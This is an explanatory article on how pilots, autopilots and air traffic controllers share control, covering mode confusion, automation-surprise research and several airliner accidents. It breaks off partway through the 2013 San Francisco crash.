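# Handing control between people and automation in aviation: autopilots, automation surprise and air traffic control tools

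## What do the autopilot, the pilots and the air traffic controller each do?

Airliners carry equipment that can steer them, set their engine power and follow a planned route without continuous input from a pilot. Wang, in *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation*, dates the first autopilot to 1912, when Lawrence Sperry invented a gyroscopic stabilizer to hold heading and altitude. Modern autopilots can follow three-dimensional paths and land the aircraft. On a typical airline flight, two pilots supervise the autopilot, while air traffic controllers on the ground, who have their own software, keep the aircraft apart from others.

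Pilots therefore spend much of a flight monitoring. People are unreliable at this, according to *Design and automation* (2019), a training booklet from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA). Yet pilots must still take back control when the automation stops or does something they did not expect.

### The equipment

The flight director shows the pilot how far to pitch and bank the aircraft to follow a chosen path, usually with a pair of bars on the main screen. A pilot flying by hand moves the controls to keep the bars centred. The autopilot uses the same kind of guidance but moves the control surfaces with its own motors. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets engine power. *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls these three together the "flight guidance system". The flight management system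 is a separate navigation computer that stores the route, calculates speeds and heights along it, and sends commands to the other three.

Pilots direct the automation in two ways. They can turn a knob on a panel to set a heading, speed or altitude, or they can let the aircraft follow the plan in the flight management system. Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022), a briefing note for crews, calls these "selected" and "managed" guidance. Selected guidance suits immediate changes, which a pilot can make with their head up. Managed guidance suits the longer term, but reprogramming it means looking down at a keyboard.

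Speed and vertical path both depend on where the nose points and how much thrust the engines give, so the autopilot and autothrottle have to divide the work. Airbus describes two ways of doing this. In a climb, the autothrottle holds a constant high thrust and the autopilot controls speed with the elevator, raising the nose if the aircraft is too fast and lowering it if it is too slow. In level flight or on the final approach, the autopilot uses the elevator to stay on the path and the autothrottle varies thrust to hold the speed. The FAA advises designers to prevent pilots from setting both systems to control speed at once.

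### Modes and the mode annunciator

A mode is a setting that determines what the autopilot or autothrottle does, such as holding an altitude or a descent rate. Usually one mode is active for thrust, another for the vertical path and another for the lateral path. Other modes may be armed, which means they will become active without further action by the pilot once the aircraft meets some condition, such as reaching a radio beam.

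Pilots read both on the mode annunciator, a line on the main flight display. *Flight guidance system*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires manufacturers to show the current mode, any armed modes, and any transitions and reversions (changes to a more basic mode without a direct command from the pilot). Manufacturers may not rely on the position of a switch to show the mode, because a switch shows only what the pilot selected, and the system may not have engaged that mode or may have since left it. The FAA also recommends different places and colours for active and armed modes, with a box or a flash for about ten seconds when an armed mode becomes active. Airbus tells crews to check the annunciator after every selection and to call the change aloud.

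### One flight, from climb to landing

Mode names vary between manufacturers, but the sequence is much the same. A pilot usually takes off by hand, following the flight director in takeoff mode, and engages the autopilot above a minimum height.

In the climb, the active lateral mode is typically lateral navigation (LNAV), which follows the route in the flight management system. The vertical mode may be vertical navigation (VNAV) or the simpler flight level change. In both vertical modes, the autothrottle holds climb thrust and the autopilot controls speed by adjusting pitch. According to *VNAV Basics* (2010), a set of slides from the US research organisation MITRE, VNAV climbs at the most economical speed unless the pilot selects another.

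Suppose the controller has cleared the flight to climb only to 24,000 feet. The pilot sets that altitude in the altitude window on the panel, and under the FAA guidance a VNAV climb should not go above it. Altitude capture mode, which is armed during the climb, becomes active near 24,000 feet and gradually levels the aircraft off. Altitude hold mode then takes over. At capture, the autopilot also starts using pitch to control altitude, and the autothrottle starts controlling speed. The vertical mode has changed twice and the thrust mode once, without the pilot touching anything after setting the altitude.

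After further climbs, the aircraft cruises in LNAV, with altitude hold or the level part of the VNAV path as its vertical mode. For the descent, VNAV follows a slope that the aircraft can fly with its engines at or near idle, but controllers often need a different descent. If a controller wants the aircraft lower sooner, the pilot can switch to vertical speed mode and set a rate of, say, 1,500 feet per minute. The autopilot then holds that rate and the autothrottle holds the speed. With the autothrottle off, the aircraft can become too slow or too fast in vertical speed mode, and the FAA asks designers to consider this combination.

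Closer to the airport, the controller assigns headings. The pilot selects heading mode and arms approach mode so that the aircraft will pick up the radio beams of the instrument landing system. *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)*, an article in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, uses this moment as its example. The annunciator shows HDG as active and LOC as armed. LOC stands for the localizer, the beam that marks the runway's centreline. When the aircraft intercepts this beam, LOC appears in green and heading mode ends. The glideslope, a second beam that descends to the runway at about three degrees, then becomes the active vertical mode. The aircraft can capture the beams only within a limited zone, which Airbus gives as within 10 nautical miles of the runway and 8 degrees of the centreline. Airbus tells pilots to check that they are inside this zone before arming approach mode.

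The pilot then usually disconnects the autopilot and lands by hand. On suitably equipped aircraft, the autopilot can stay on to touchdown, using a flare mode to raise the nose when the aircraft is just above the runway. If the landing cannot go ahead, the pilot selects go-around mode, and the aircraft climbs away even if the altitude window is still set to a lower altitude.

### Manual and automatic flight overlap

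It is tempting to think of the autopilot as simply on or off, with a human flying in one case and a machine in the other. Airline practice is messier. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines on procedures and training, counts as manual flight any operation in which the pilot physically controls pitch, roll, yaw "and/or thrust". A pilot who moves the thrust levers while the autopilot steers is therefore doing some manual flying. The same guidance has pilots practise five combinations:

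- flight director, autopilot and autothrottle all off
- flight director only
- autothrottle only
- flight director and autothrottle, with the pilot steering
- flight director and autopilot, with the pilot setting thrust

Airbus describes "levels" of automation, from managed guidance through selected guidance to hand flying, and tells pilots to use the right level for the task. The FAA is wary of that language because pilots can choose the features independently, and the combinations do not fall into a single order. The FAA's view seems more accurate. For example, autopilot with manual thrust is not clearly a higher or lower level than hand flying with autothrottle. But thinking in levels is still useful in practice, because a crew who doubt what the aircraft is doing then know to move toward more direct control.

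### The two pilots and the pilot in command

At any given time, one pilot is the pilot flying, who directs the flight path. The other is the pilot monitoring, who checks the path and the aircraft's systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. The pilot monitoring also handles other work where possible, such as messages to the company. Either the captain or the first officer may be the pilot flying. The FAA says the pilot flying "is always controlling the airplane", whether the automation is on or off. When the autopilot is engaged, that pilot controls the aircraft by choosing modes and targets.

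When the two pilots exchange roles, the FAA recommends that one offer the controls aloud, the other accept them aloud, and the first repeat the offer and look to confirm the exchange. The procedure is formal because accident and incident analyses include cases where the pilot monitoring took over at a critical moment and the startled colleague did not switch to monitoring, leaving both flying and nobody checking.

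One person, the pilot in command, is legally responsible for the operation of the aircraft. On an airliner, this is normally the captain. Under the US rule, section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation and is "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency demands, but must afterwards send a written report if the FAA requests one. The section contains no exception for automated flight, so a captain remains responsible while the first officer is the pilot flying and the autopilot is moving the controls.

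### The controller

Controllers divide the sky into blocks called sectors, and a controller or small team is responsible for each. They give pilots clearances (permission to fly a certain route or at a certain level) and instructions to turn, climb, descend or change speed. When a controller gives an instruction by radio, a pilot has to enter it on the panel or in the flight management system.

The controller's main task is to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, which is called separation. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic course at NATS, the British air traffic company, where trainees must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft may therefore cross at the same point on the map if one is at least 1,000 feet above the other.

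Besides meeting the separation minimum at each moment, trainees learn to control traffic so that, as far as possible, aircraft will stay separated even if the controller issues no further instruction. For example, one aircraft may need to climb through the level of a second whose track crosses its own. The controller can clear the first aircraft to a level 1,000 feet below the second and leave it there, which is safe if the radio then fails. Or the controller can turn the second aircraft to pass behind the first, and then allow the full climb. Before an aircraft leaves the sector, the controller also agrees with the neighbouring sector's controller where it will cross the boundary and at what level. This is called coordination.

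Traffic flow managers, unlike sector controllers, work hours ahead. They compare the number of flights due in a sector or at an airport with the number it can handle. If there are too many, they may hold departures on the ground or reroute flights. This keeps controllers from being overloaded, but sector controllers still have to keep individual aircraft apart from minute to minute.

Autopilots and air traffic control tools can use different kinds of software. A conventional autopilot follows fixed rules that engineers set in advance for how each mode responds and what triggers each mode change. Some newer air traffic control tools use machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data or repeated trials. Carvell and colleagues trace research on automating controllers' decisions from rule-based systems to deep reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and reward.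 But the system they judged closest to automating those decisions, a Eurocontrol prototype called ARGOS, uses hand-built rules of thumb.

### Four forms of handover

A handover is any transfer of control between automation and a person. The takeover is the person's part in it: noticing, understanding, deciding and acting.

Pilots routinely disconnect the autopilot on purpose, for example to land. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a quick-disconnect button on each pilot's control wheel, or its equivalent, and another on the thrust levers. Each autopilot disconnection must trigger a light and a sound distinct from every other cockpit warning, while autothrottle disconnection requires only a caution, a lower grade of alert. In normal conditions, disconnecting the automation must not cause more than a minor movement of the aircraft.

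In an uncommanded disconnection, the autopilot disconnects without the pilot requesting it. *Uncommanded Autopilot Disconnect*, also from SKYbrary, lists causes including faults in the autopilot or in the units that supply its data, a jammed control surface, and activation of the stick shaker, which warns of a stall. The aircraft may be hard to handle when the pilot takes over. If ice has built up unevenly, for example, the autopilot may have been using nearly all its available force to keep the wings level, and the aircraft will start to roll when that force disappears. The FAA therefore wants an alert before such a disconnection, an approach nicknamed "bark before bite". For a simple loss of one autopilot, Airbus has the crew engage the second immediately.

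Pilots intervene when the automation is still working but the aircraft is not doing what they intended. Airbus tells them to switch to selected guidance or fly by hand at that point, rather than try to reprogram the automation. It also tells them to disconnect the autopilot with the button and never to overpower it. Designers still have to allow for a pilot who pulls on the controls without disconnecting first, perhaps in response to an immediate climb instruction from TCAS, the on-board collision avoidance system. FAA guidance is that the autopilot should disengage under a significant force, about 25 pounds on some aircraft types.

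Automation can also take control from a pilot. Envelope protection stops or resists inputs that would stall, overspeed or overstress the aircraft. Some autothrottles "wake up" and add thrust when speed falls too low, and the FAA asks that the crew be able to see that this has happened and why. Automation may also override a target the pilot has chosen. An aircraft in altitude hold that exceeds its maximum operating speed by some margin, 6 knots in the FAA's example, may leave the selected altitude and climb to slow down. If the excess is smaller, the FAA prefers the aircraft to stay level, because climbing could take it toward other traffic.

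## How does a pilot lose track of what the autopilot is doing?

In the climb described earlier, the modes changed several times after the pilot set a single altitude. A pilot who misses one of those changes, or misunderstands what the new mode will do, has a false belief about the automation, which is called mode confusion. It may do no harm for several minutes, until the aircraft does something the pilot does not expect, which is called an automation surprise. Surprises have other causes too, such as a failed sensor, but mode confusion has been studied the most, and it can arise in several ways.

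### One dial for two modes

The Airbus A320 has a knob on its autopilot panel that sets the descent in one of two modes. In vertical speed mode, the pilot dials a rate in feet per minute. In flight path angle mode, the pilot dials a slope in degrees, and the autopilot flies whatever rate keeps the aircraft on that slope. A separate button switches between the modes. It also switches the lateral reference, so vertical speed is always paired with the aircraft's heading, and flight path angle with its track, which is its direction of travel over the ground.

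On early A320s, one knob set either the slope or the rate of descent, depending on the mode, and its window showed two digits in both modes. A slope of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", according to *Airbus A320-111*, an entry in the FAA's accident library.

The two settings produce very different descents. The descent rate on a slope is the distance the aircraft covers over the ground each minute, multiplied by the tangent of the angle. At 145 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet per minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577:

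14,700 × 0.0577 ≈ 850 feet per minute

The same digits in vertical speed mode command 3,300 feet per minute, nearly four times as much.

On 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an A320 from Lyon, flew into a mountain near Strasbourg at night while descending at 3,300 feet per minute. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the crew had planned an instrument landing system approach to one end of the runway but ended up approaching the other end, which had no glideslope beam, so they had to set the descent themselves. The captain correctly converted the 5.5% slope on the chart to 3.3 degrees. A controller then gave him headings to steer, and he flew them in heading mode, which left the panel in vertical speed mode. Air Inter's procedure was to switch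 to track and flight path angle before the turn toward the runway.

The turn left the aircraft to one side of the approach course. Both pilots were busy correcting this and configuring the aircraft for landing when the captain started the descent about 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon. The aircraft hit the mountain 58 seconds later with the autopilot still engaged.

The flight recorder had not stored the vertical mode, so the investigators simulated the descent in both flight path angle mode and vertical speed mode. In flight path angle mode, the closest they could get to the recorded descent was about 3,050 feet per minute, using the steepest angle the panel accepts, 9.9 degrees. The elevator jolts slightly when the autopilot begins to ease the aircraft onto its target rate. In the simulations, this jolt came at about 1,960 feet per minute in flight path angle mode and 2,250 in vertical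 speed mode, and on the recording it came at about 2,250. The Commission judged that vertical speed mode was "almost certainly" active.

*Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) reports that the Commission of Investigation could not establish "with any degree of certainty" why the captain had dialled 33. The Commission considered two explanations "quite probable". The captain may have believed he was in flight path angle mode, either because he forgot to press the changeover button or because he pressed an identical button nearby that switches the altitude display to metres. Or he may have known he was in vertical speed mode and mechanically dialled the number from his briefing. The Commission considered a fault in the panel "very improbable".

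People often cite the Strasbourg crash as the standard case of mode confusion, which is probably fair. But if the captain dialled a number from memory, his only mistake was about what that number meant in the mode he correctly believed was active.

In either case, the crew had most of a minute to notice. The vertical speed needle was against its stop at 2,000 feet per minute, and the actual figure appeared beside it in amber. The flight director bars were centred because the aircraft was following the selected rate exactly. The main flight display did not show the selected rate, and on the panel the letters identifying the mode were a third the size of the digits. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the first officer 61. They omitted the required height checks during the descent. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*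 (1993) included showing the vertical target on the main display and using unambiguous digits on the panel. According to the FAA, the redesigned panel displayed the rate this crew had selected as "-3300".

### Changes without a command

At Strasbourg the captain turned a knob, but many modes change without anyone touching the controls. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) calls these "indirect mode changes". They may happen because of an instruction the crew programmed earlier, because the aircraft exceeded a speed or other limit, or as a brief transition between modes the crew selected.

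One of the FAA's examples is a VNAV descent in a Boeing. The aircraft is following its calculated path toward a point that it must cross at a set altitude, and the annunciator shows VNAV PTH. If a tailwind pushes the speed past its tolerance, the autopilot stops using pitch to hold the path and starts using it to control speed, and the annunciator changes to VNAV SPD. That change is the crew's only indication that the aircraft has left the path and will probably miss the altitude.

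Some indirect changes are reversions. With the flaps in the position used at Strasbourg, the A320's speed limit was 200 knots. According to the Commission of Investigation, if the speed had reached 204 knots, the autopilot would have switched from vertical speed mode to open descent or open climb (Airbus's versions of flight level change), depending on the altitude in the window. So if a pilot had already set a higher altitude for a possible go-around, a descending aircraft could unexpectedly begin to climb. A similar mode change, also triggered by exceeding a flap speed limit, contributed to an Airbus A310's stall near Paris in 1994.

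During altitude capture, a new altitude setting may have no effect. Suppose an aircraft is climbing to 10,000 feet and enters capture mode at 9,300. The controller then asks for 9,000 feet, and the pilot turns the altitude window down to 9,000, but the aircraft keeps climbing. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, put a case like this to airline pilots. They explain that the automation no longer responds to new inputs once it is in capture mode. The crew cannot set the height at which capture begins, because it varies with the aircraft's energy, so turning the same knob may work on one flight but not on the next.

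When a pilot arms a mode, the aircraft responds only later, when the mode engages. If a pilot arms the localizer on a heading that meets the beam at a sharp angle, and the aircraft is fast and close to the ground station, the autopilot cannot complete the turn within its bank limit, so the aircraft flies through the beam and comes back from the other side.

A mode may also not take effect as soon as the pilot selects it. In another case that Mauro and colleagues used, a pilot takes off toward a hill, engages the autopilot and presses the heading button to turn away. The aircraft continues straight ahead because the automation restricts turns until the aircraft has climbed to a certain height. Most aircraft do not display that height, and the crew cannot change it.

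Disconnecting part of the automation can leave the rest in an unsuitable mode. Suppose an aircraft is descending in flight level change mode, with the engines at idle and the autopilot controlling speed. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and levels off by hand, leaving the autothrottle on to maintain speed. But the autothrottle is still in the mode that holds idle thrust. If the pilot holds the altitude instead of following the flight director, the aircraft will lose speed unless its autothrottle "wakes up" in that situation.

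The FAA warned in 1996 that mixing manual and automatic control can hide trends in speed and flight path and make it hard to tell who or what is controlling the aircraft. Some airlines encouraged the practice to keep pilots' manual skills fresh, and the FAA accepted it where it matched the manufacturer's assumptions and crews had trained for it.

### What pilots look at

Researchers worried about these problems before most of the aircraft above entered service. In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry questioned the assumption that automating more of a pilot's work would eliminate human error. Wiener then surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757, one of the first airliners with computer screens in place of most dials. His 1989 report for NASA popularized the questions pilots ask about their automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next?

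In 1994, Nadine Sarter and David Woods published an experiment in which 20 airline pilots flew a simulator scenario with events designed to test their knowledge of the flight management system and their ability to keep track of its modes. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but unusual, time-critical ones exposed most of the gaps in their understanding. Sarter and Woods later ran a full-mission simulation on the A320, a more advanced aircraft, and reported in 2000 that mode errors and surprises still occurred. They also found more opportunities for pilots to intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable.

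De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, summarise the conditions that this line of research identified: the automation acts without a command immediately beforehand, its users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Pilots are supposed to get this feedback largely from the mode annunciator. In a 2007 study, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used eye-tracking to test whether pilots read it. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator, with several difficult automation events. They looked at basic information such as speed and altitude much more than at the annunciator. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at the annunciator but did not work out what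 the new mode meant for the aircraft.

The study used 20 pilots and a deliberately difficult scenario, so we cannot use it to estimate how often this happens on ordinary flights. But it provides direct evidence of where pilots look, which accident reports and questionnaires cannot.

A pilot can also miss a mode change simply by looking elsewhere. A box appears around a new mode to attract attention, but the Commission of Investigation estimated that a pilot can read the letters only when looking within about 2 degrees of them. Outside that range, the pilot may notice the box appear but cannot read the mode inside it. A pilot absorbed in the navigation display may not notice even the box.

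Following a fatal Airbus crash at Nagoya in 1994, the FAA set up a team with NASA, European regulators and university advisers to study how crews interact with automation. The team heard concerns about mode awareness for every aircraft type it examined. Its 1996 report lists eight factors that make modes hard to follow:

- Annunciations are short codes that compete with larger, more graphic displays, and one code can mean different things in different situations.
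- Pilots have no standard scan for checking modes, and airlines and manufacturers disagree about whether crews should call out every change.
- Modes change indirectly.
- Similar modes have different names on different aircraft, as open descent and flight level change do, and appear in different places on the display.
- Modes with the same purpose can fly different paths. One aircraft may descend in a straight line between two altitude restrictions, while another stays level until it can descend at idle.
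- There are too many modes. Pilots may have five or more to choose from for a descent.
- Crews find the controls and displays complicated, particularly for the vertical modes.
- On some aircraft, a button lights up when the pilot selects a mode, whether or not that mode has engaged.

The number of modes is hard to reduce because each mode had at least one airline that wanted it, although none of the airlines that commented used every mode. Someone suggested to the team that manufacturers could stop displaying brief transitional modes such as altitude capture, since pilots do not select them. The team disagreed because a crew needs to know about any state that changes how the aircraft will respond to them. The case of the ineffective altitude setting supports the team's view. The team based its list of factors on incident reports, earlier research and interviews, and did not measure how much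 each factor contributes.

### Missing information and wrong mental models

A pilot's expectations come from a mental model, meaning a general understanding of how the automation works, and from information about what the aircraft and its automation are doing now. Trippe and Mauro (2015) argue in *Understanding Automation Surprise* that when a pilot is surprised, one or the other must have been faulty.

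If the captain at Strasbourg forgot the changeover button, he didn't know he was in vertical speed mode, though he may have known perfectly well what a setting of 33 does in that mode. A pilot can also know which mode is active but misunderstand how it works. During altitude capture, for example, a pilot can see from the annunciator that capture is active and still expect the altitude window to work.

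Trippe and Mauro analysed 234 reports of surprises that US airline pilots filed with a confidential safety reporting system in 2012. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. The unexpected event was a mode change by itself in only ten reports. The FAA, drawing partly on Sarter and Woods's work, likewise observed that crews tend to discover a problem from the aircraft's movements, even though the relevant information is already on a display.

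The reports also contain many cases where the automation did what the crew had set it to do. Trippe and Mauro could identify what started the trouble in 213 reports, and in 140 of these the pilots had made an error in operating the automation. In 73 of the 140, they were trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control. In a typical case, a pilot makes a mistake entering a new route and discovers it when the aircraft turns the wrong way. Pilots file these reports voluntarily, so the figures cover only the surprises they thought worth reporting.

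It is hard to tell from such a report whether a pilot missed something or misunderstood it. The questionnaire that Mauro and colleagues used is better for this. They described five surprises to airline pilots and asked for possible explanations, then analysed the answers of 178 pilots. The description included what the pilot did and what the aircraft did, so nobody could go wrong by overlooking an annunciation. The share of pilots who gave only acceptable explanations varied widely:

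| Surprise | Pilots giving only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| Aircraft flies through the localizer | 83% |
| Aircraft does not respond to a new altitude during capture | 49% |
| Aircraft does not turn immediately after takeoff | 48% |
| Aircraft does not join the approach after a runway change | 29% |
| Aircraft misses altitude restrictions in a VNAV descent | 21% |

Mauro and colleagues suggest that pilots understood the localizer case because it has an equivalent in manual flying, where a pilot who turns too late also overshoots. The runway change has no such equivalent. Entering a new runway can leave a gap in the stored route, and the aircraft may then continue on its last heading. The problem does not arise if the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share, so the system can seem to the pilot to work or fail at random.

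Pilots' flight hours, rank and source of automation training did not predict how well they did. This counts against the idea that pilots pick up a good mental model just from experience. However, the researchers told participants that some of the scenarios might not apply to the aircraft they were flying. Some wrong answers may therefore show unfamiliarity with another type of aircraft, which is less worrying than misunderstanding one's own.

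Better displays can supply missing information, but a wrong mental model calls for training or simpler automation. In practice the two causes overlap, because a pilot's mental model also determines where the pilot looks. A pilot who doesn't know that VNAV can stop following its path has little reason to check for the three letters that indicate it has. The pilots in the eye-tracking study who looked at an annunciation without understanding what it implied would not have benefited much from a brighter one.

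### Complacency or ordinary sense-making?

De Boer and Dekker dispute the view, common to much of this research, that a surprise results from a lapse in the pilot's awareness. They compare two models from earlier work. In the first, which I will call the complacency model, people who trust automation too much pay less attention to it and so lose awareness of what it is doing. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed this model in 2010.

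Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field proposed a sense-making model in 2016. In their account, people always interpret what they see through their current picture of the situation. They fit new observations into that picture until the mismatch becomes too large. They then revise the picture, and this moment of revision is the surprise.

De Boer and Dekker object to the complacency model partly on principle. Calling a pilot complacent requires a standard for how much attention would have been enough, and they think that terms like "complacency" blame the operator without explaining anything. The Commission of Investigation made a related point about Strasbourg, that nobody can operate a system without trusting it between checks, because the alternative is to check everything continuously. Every pilot therefore has to compromise between monitoring too little and being overwhelmed.

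To test the models, De Boer and Dekker used a survey of 200 airline pilots in the Netherlands, 180 of whom described their most recent automation surprise. They derived three contrasting predictions:

- On the complacency model, a surprise should considerably reduce trust in the automation. In fact, 59% reported no change in trust, and only 9% reported a reduction in the upper half of the scale.
- The complacency model also implies that an alert or a colleague will usually reveal the problem. But 89% of pilots said they had noticed it themselves, against 7% who credited an alerting system and 5% a colleague.
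- If complacency is the cause, pilots should mention too much trust and poor awareness more often than lack of knowledge. They named too much trust in 38 cases and poor awareness in 25. The most common answer, in 63% of events, was a system malfunction.

De Boer and Dekker conclude that all three results favour sense-making. The result on trust is the most convincing, since it contradicts a fairly definite prediction. The other two are weaker, because pilots can only describe surprises they know about and may prefer to remember catching the problem themselves. No pilot in the survey credited air traffic control with noticing the problem, but in Trippe and Mauro's reports controllers noticed it before the crew, or at the same time, in 20% of cases. A pilot who did notice the problem may also have been monitoring poorly until then.

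The result on causes depends heavily on interpretation. De Boer and Dekker count "system malfunction" as a lack of understanding because aircraft systems rarely fail. That is plausible for many of the events, but the survey did not check it. Their figures of 12% for excessive trust and 8% for poor awareness are shares of the 315 reasons that pilots named, whereas their figure for malfunctions is a share of the 180 events. As shares of events, excessive trust is 21% and poor awareness is 14%. The figure for lack of knowledge is 19%. If that is also a share of events, pilots blamed excessive trust about as often as lack of knowledge.

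Pilots who were not paying attention may not know it, so it is hard to learn whether they were complacent by asking them. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge the limits of self-reports. The survey gives good reason to doubt that surprises usually destroy trust, but it cannot show that poor monitoring is unimportant, and the eye-tracking results suggest that it matters.

The two models are also easier to combine than the debate between them suggests. At Strasbourg, the captain noticed the speed rising 28 seconds before impact and extended the airbrakes. He had looked at the right display but interpreted the speed to fit his belief that the descent was normal. Sense-making explains this better than inattention does. But the crew had also stopped checking height against distance. Ten seconds after he noticed the speed, the aircraft was 9 nautical miles from the beacon and about 550 feet below the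 minimum height for that point. Calling out the height then would have contradicted his belief much more directly than the rising speed did, and the crew would have had 18 seconds to act.

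## What happened on flights where the crew misread the mode?

The captain at Strasbourg may never have realised that he was in the wrong mode. Some later crews also missed a change on the mode annunciator, but in other cases a pilot saw the new mode within seconds and the aircraft still left its path. Three fatal crashes and four recent Australian incidents include examples of both. All seven happened during the descent to land, when a crew has the least height and time to sort out a problem.

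### Nagoya, 1994: pushing against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R, crashed at Nagoya in Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the first officer was flying the approach by hand when, at about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go lever, a switch on the thrust levers that selects go-around mode. Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off instead of continuing down the glideslope.

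The captain noticed at once and told the first officer to disengage go-around mode, then warned him twice that the aircraft was still in it. But neither pilot got the aircraft out of the mode. The first officer pushed the nose down to return to the glideslope, and 13 seconds after he triggered the lever, the crew engaged both autopilots without clearly announcing it.

An airliner's tail has two surfaces that control pitch. The pilot moves the elevator, the hinged part at the back, with the control column. The much larger stabilizer in front of it tilts slowly to relieve the load on the elevator, which is called trimming. In go-around mode, the autopilots were commanding a climb. Since the first officer was holding the elevator nose-down, they kept tilting the stabilizer nose-up. Over about 18 seconds it went from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. The effects of the two surfaces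 largely cancelled out, so the aircraft kept descending toward the runway while it went further out of trim. The autopilots were on for only 30 seconds, but the stabilizer stayed at that angle after they were off. In the later Boeing 737 MAX accidents, automation also moved the stabilizer against the pilots, but nose-down.

The captain took over at about 510 feet, 57 seconds after the first officer triggered the lever. Around this time, alpha floor, a protection that adds thrust when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle, increased engine power and pushed the nose up further. The captain decided to go around. With full nose-up trim and high thrust, the aircraft climbed steeply to about 1,730 feet, stalled, and hit the ground 43 seconds after he took control.

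It is unclear which mode the crew thought was active by the end. They knew at first that go-around mode was on, but they may later have believed that they had disengaged it or that pushing on the column would override it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that neither pilot sufficiently understood the mode change or what happens when a pilot overrides the autopilot. The annunciator and the heavy force on the column both indicated that the autopilot was still opposing their inputs, but the aircraft had no direct warning of a badly trimmed stabilizer.

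The Commission listed 12 causal factors, covering both the crew and the aircraft. It criticised the pilots for continuing to push against strong resistance, for poor coordination and for the captain's late takeover. It also found that a pilot could trigger the go lever while handling the thrust levers normally, and that Airbus's manual described the automation unclearly.

Airbus had already published a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the column in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus had recommended the change but not required it, and China Airlines had not yet made it on this aircraft. The aircraft was above 400 feet the whole time the autopilots were on, so the modification would probably have disconnected them before the stabilizer had moved far.

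### Amsterdam, 2009: idle thrust at 2,000 feet

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on 25 February 2009. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the crash back to a faulty radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground.

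The aircraft had two of these altimeters, and the left one read minus 8 feet while the aircraft was far above the ground. The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter unless the system detected a fault in it, and the system detected none. With the flaps extended and the height apparently below zero, the autothrottle changed to "retard flare", a mode that reduces thrust to idle for touchdown and normally engages below 27 feet. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which worked, so it continued to follow the glideslope. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to maintain lift.

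The crew had selected 144 knots and evidently expected the autothrottle to hold that speed. At first, the only indication that it would not was the word RETARD on both pilots' displays. The pilots would have expected idle thrust for a while anyway, because a controller had kept the flight at 2,000 feet until it was above the glideslope, and the aircraft had to lose height and speed to get down to it.

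They were also busy. The first officer was new to airline flying, and the captain was instructing him. Both were still working through the landing checklist, which the airline's procedures required them to finish by 1,000 feet. A third pilot was on board to catch things the other two missed, but he was passing messages to and from the cabin crew.

The speed fell below 144 knots at 750 feet. At 126 knots the frame around the speed display changed colour and flashed. Nobody reacted until the stick shaker started at 460 feet. The Board estimates that the crew had not been watching speed and pitch closely for about 24 seconds before that.

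The crew could still have recovered if they had acted immediately. The first officer pushed the control column and the thrust levers forward, but the captain then took control, which apparently interrupted him. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle. The captain disconnected it, but nobody added thrust again until nine seconds after the stick shaker started. By then the aircraft had stalled and was about 350 feet above the ground.

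The Board attributed the crash to the altimeter fault, the autothrottle's response to it, and the crew's failure to monitor speed and pitch and to carry out the stall recovery correctly. It called the accident a "convergence of circumstances" that also included the controller's handling of the approach and the unfinished checklist.

### San Francisco, 2013: an autothrottle that had stopped controlling speed

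On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people on board, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

The crew were making a visual approach, guided by the view of the runway instead of radio beams. They began in a good position, 14 nautical miles out and only slightly high. According to an NTSB abstract in SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, they then accepted an instruction to keep 180 knots until 5 miles from the runway and mismanaged the descent, which left them too high.

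The pilot flying selected flight level change mode to descend faster. But the altitude window was already set to 3,000 feet in case of a go-around, and the aircraft was below that, so the autopilot began a climb and the autothrottle added thrust. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. On the 777, this switched the autothrottle to hold mode, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot put them and does not control speed.

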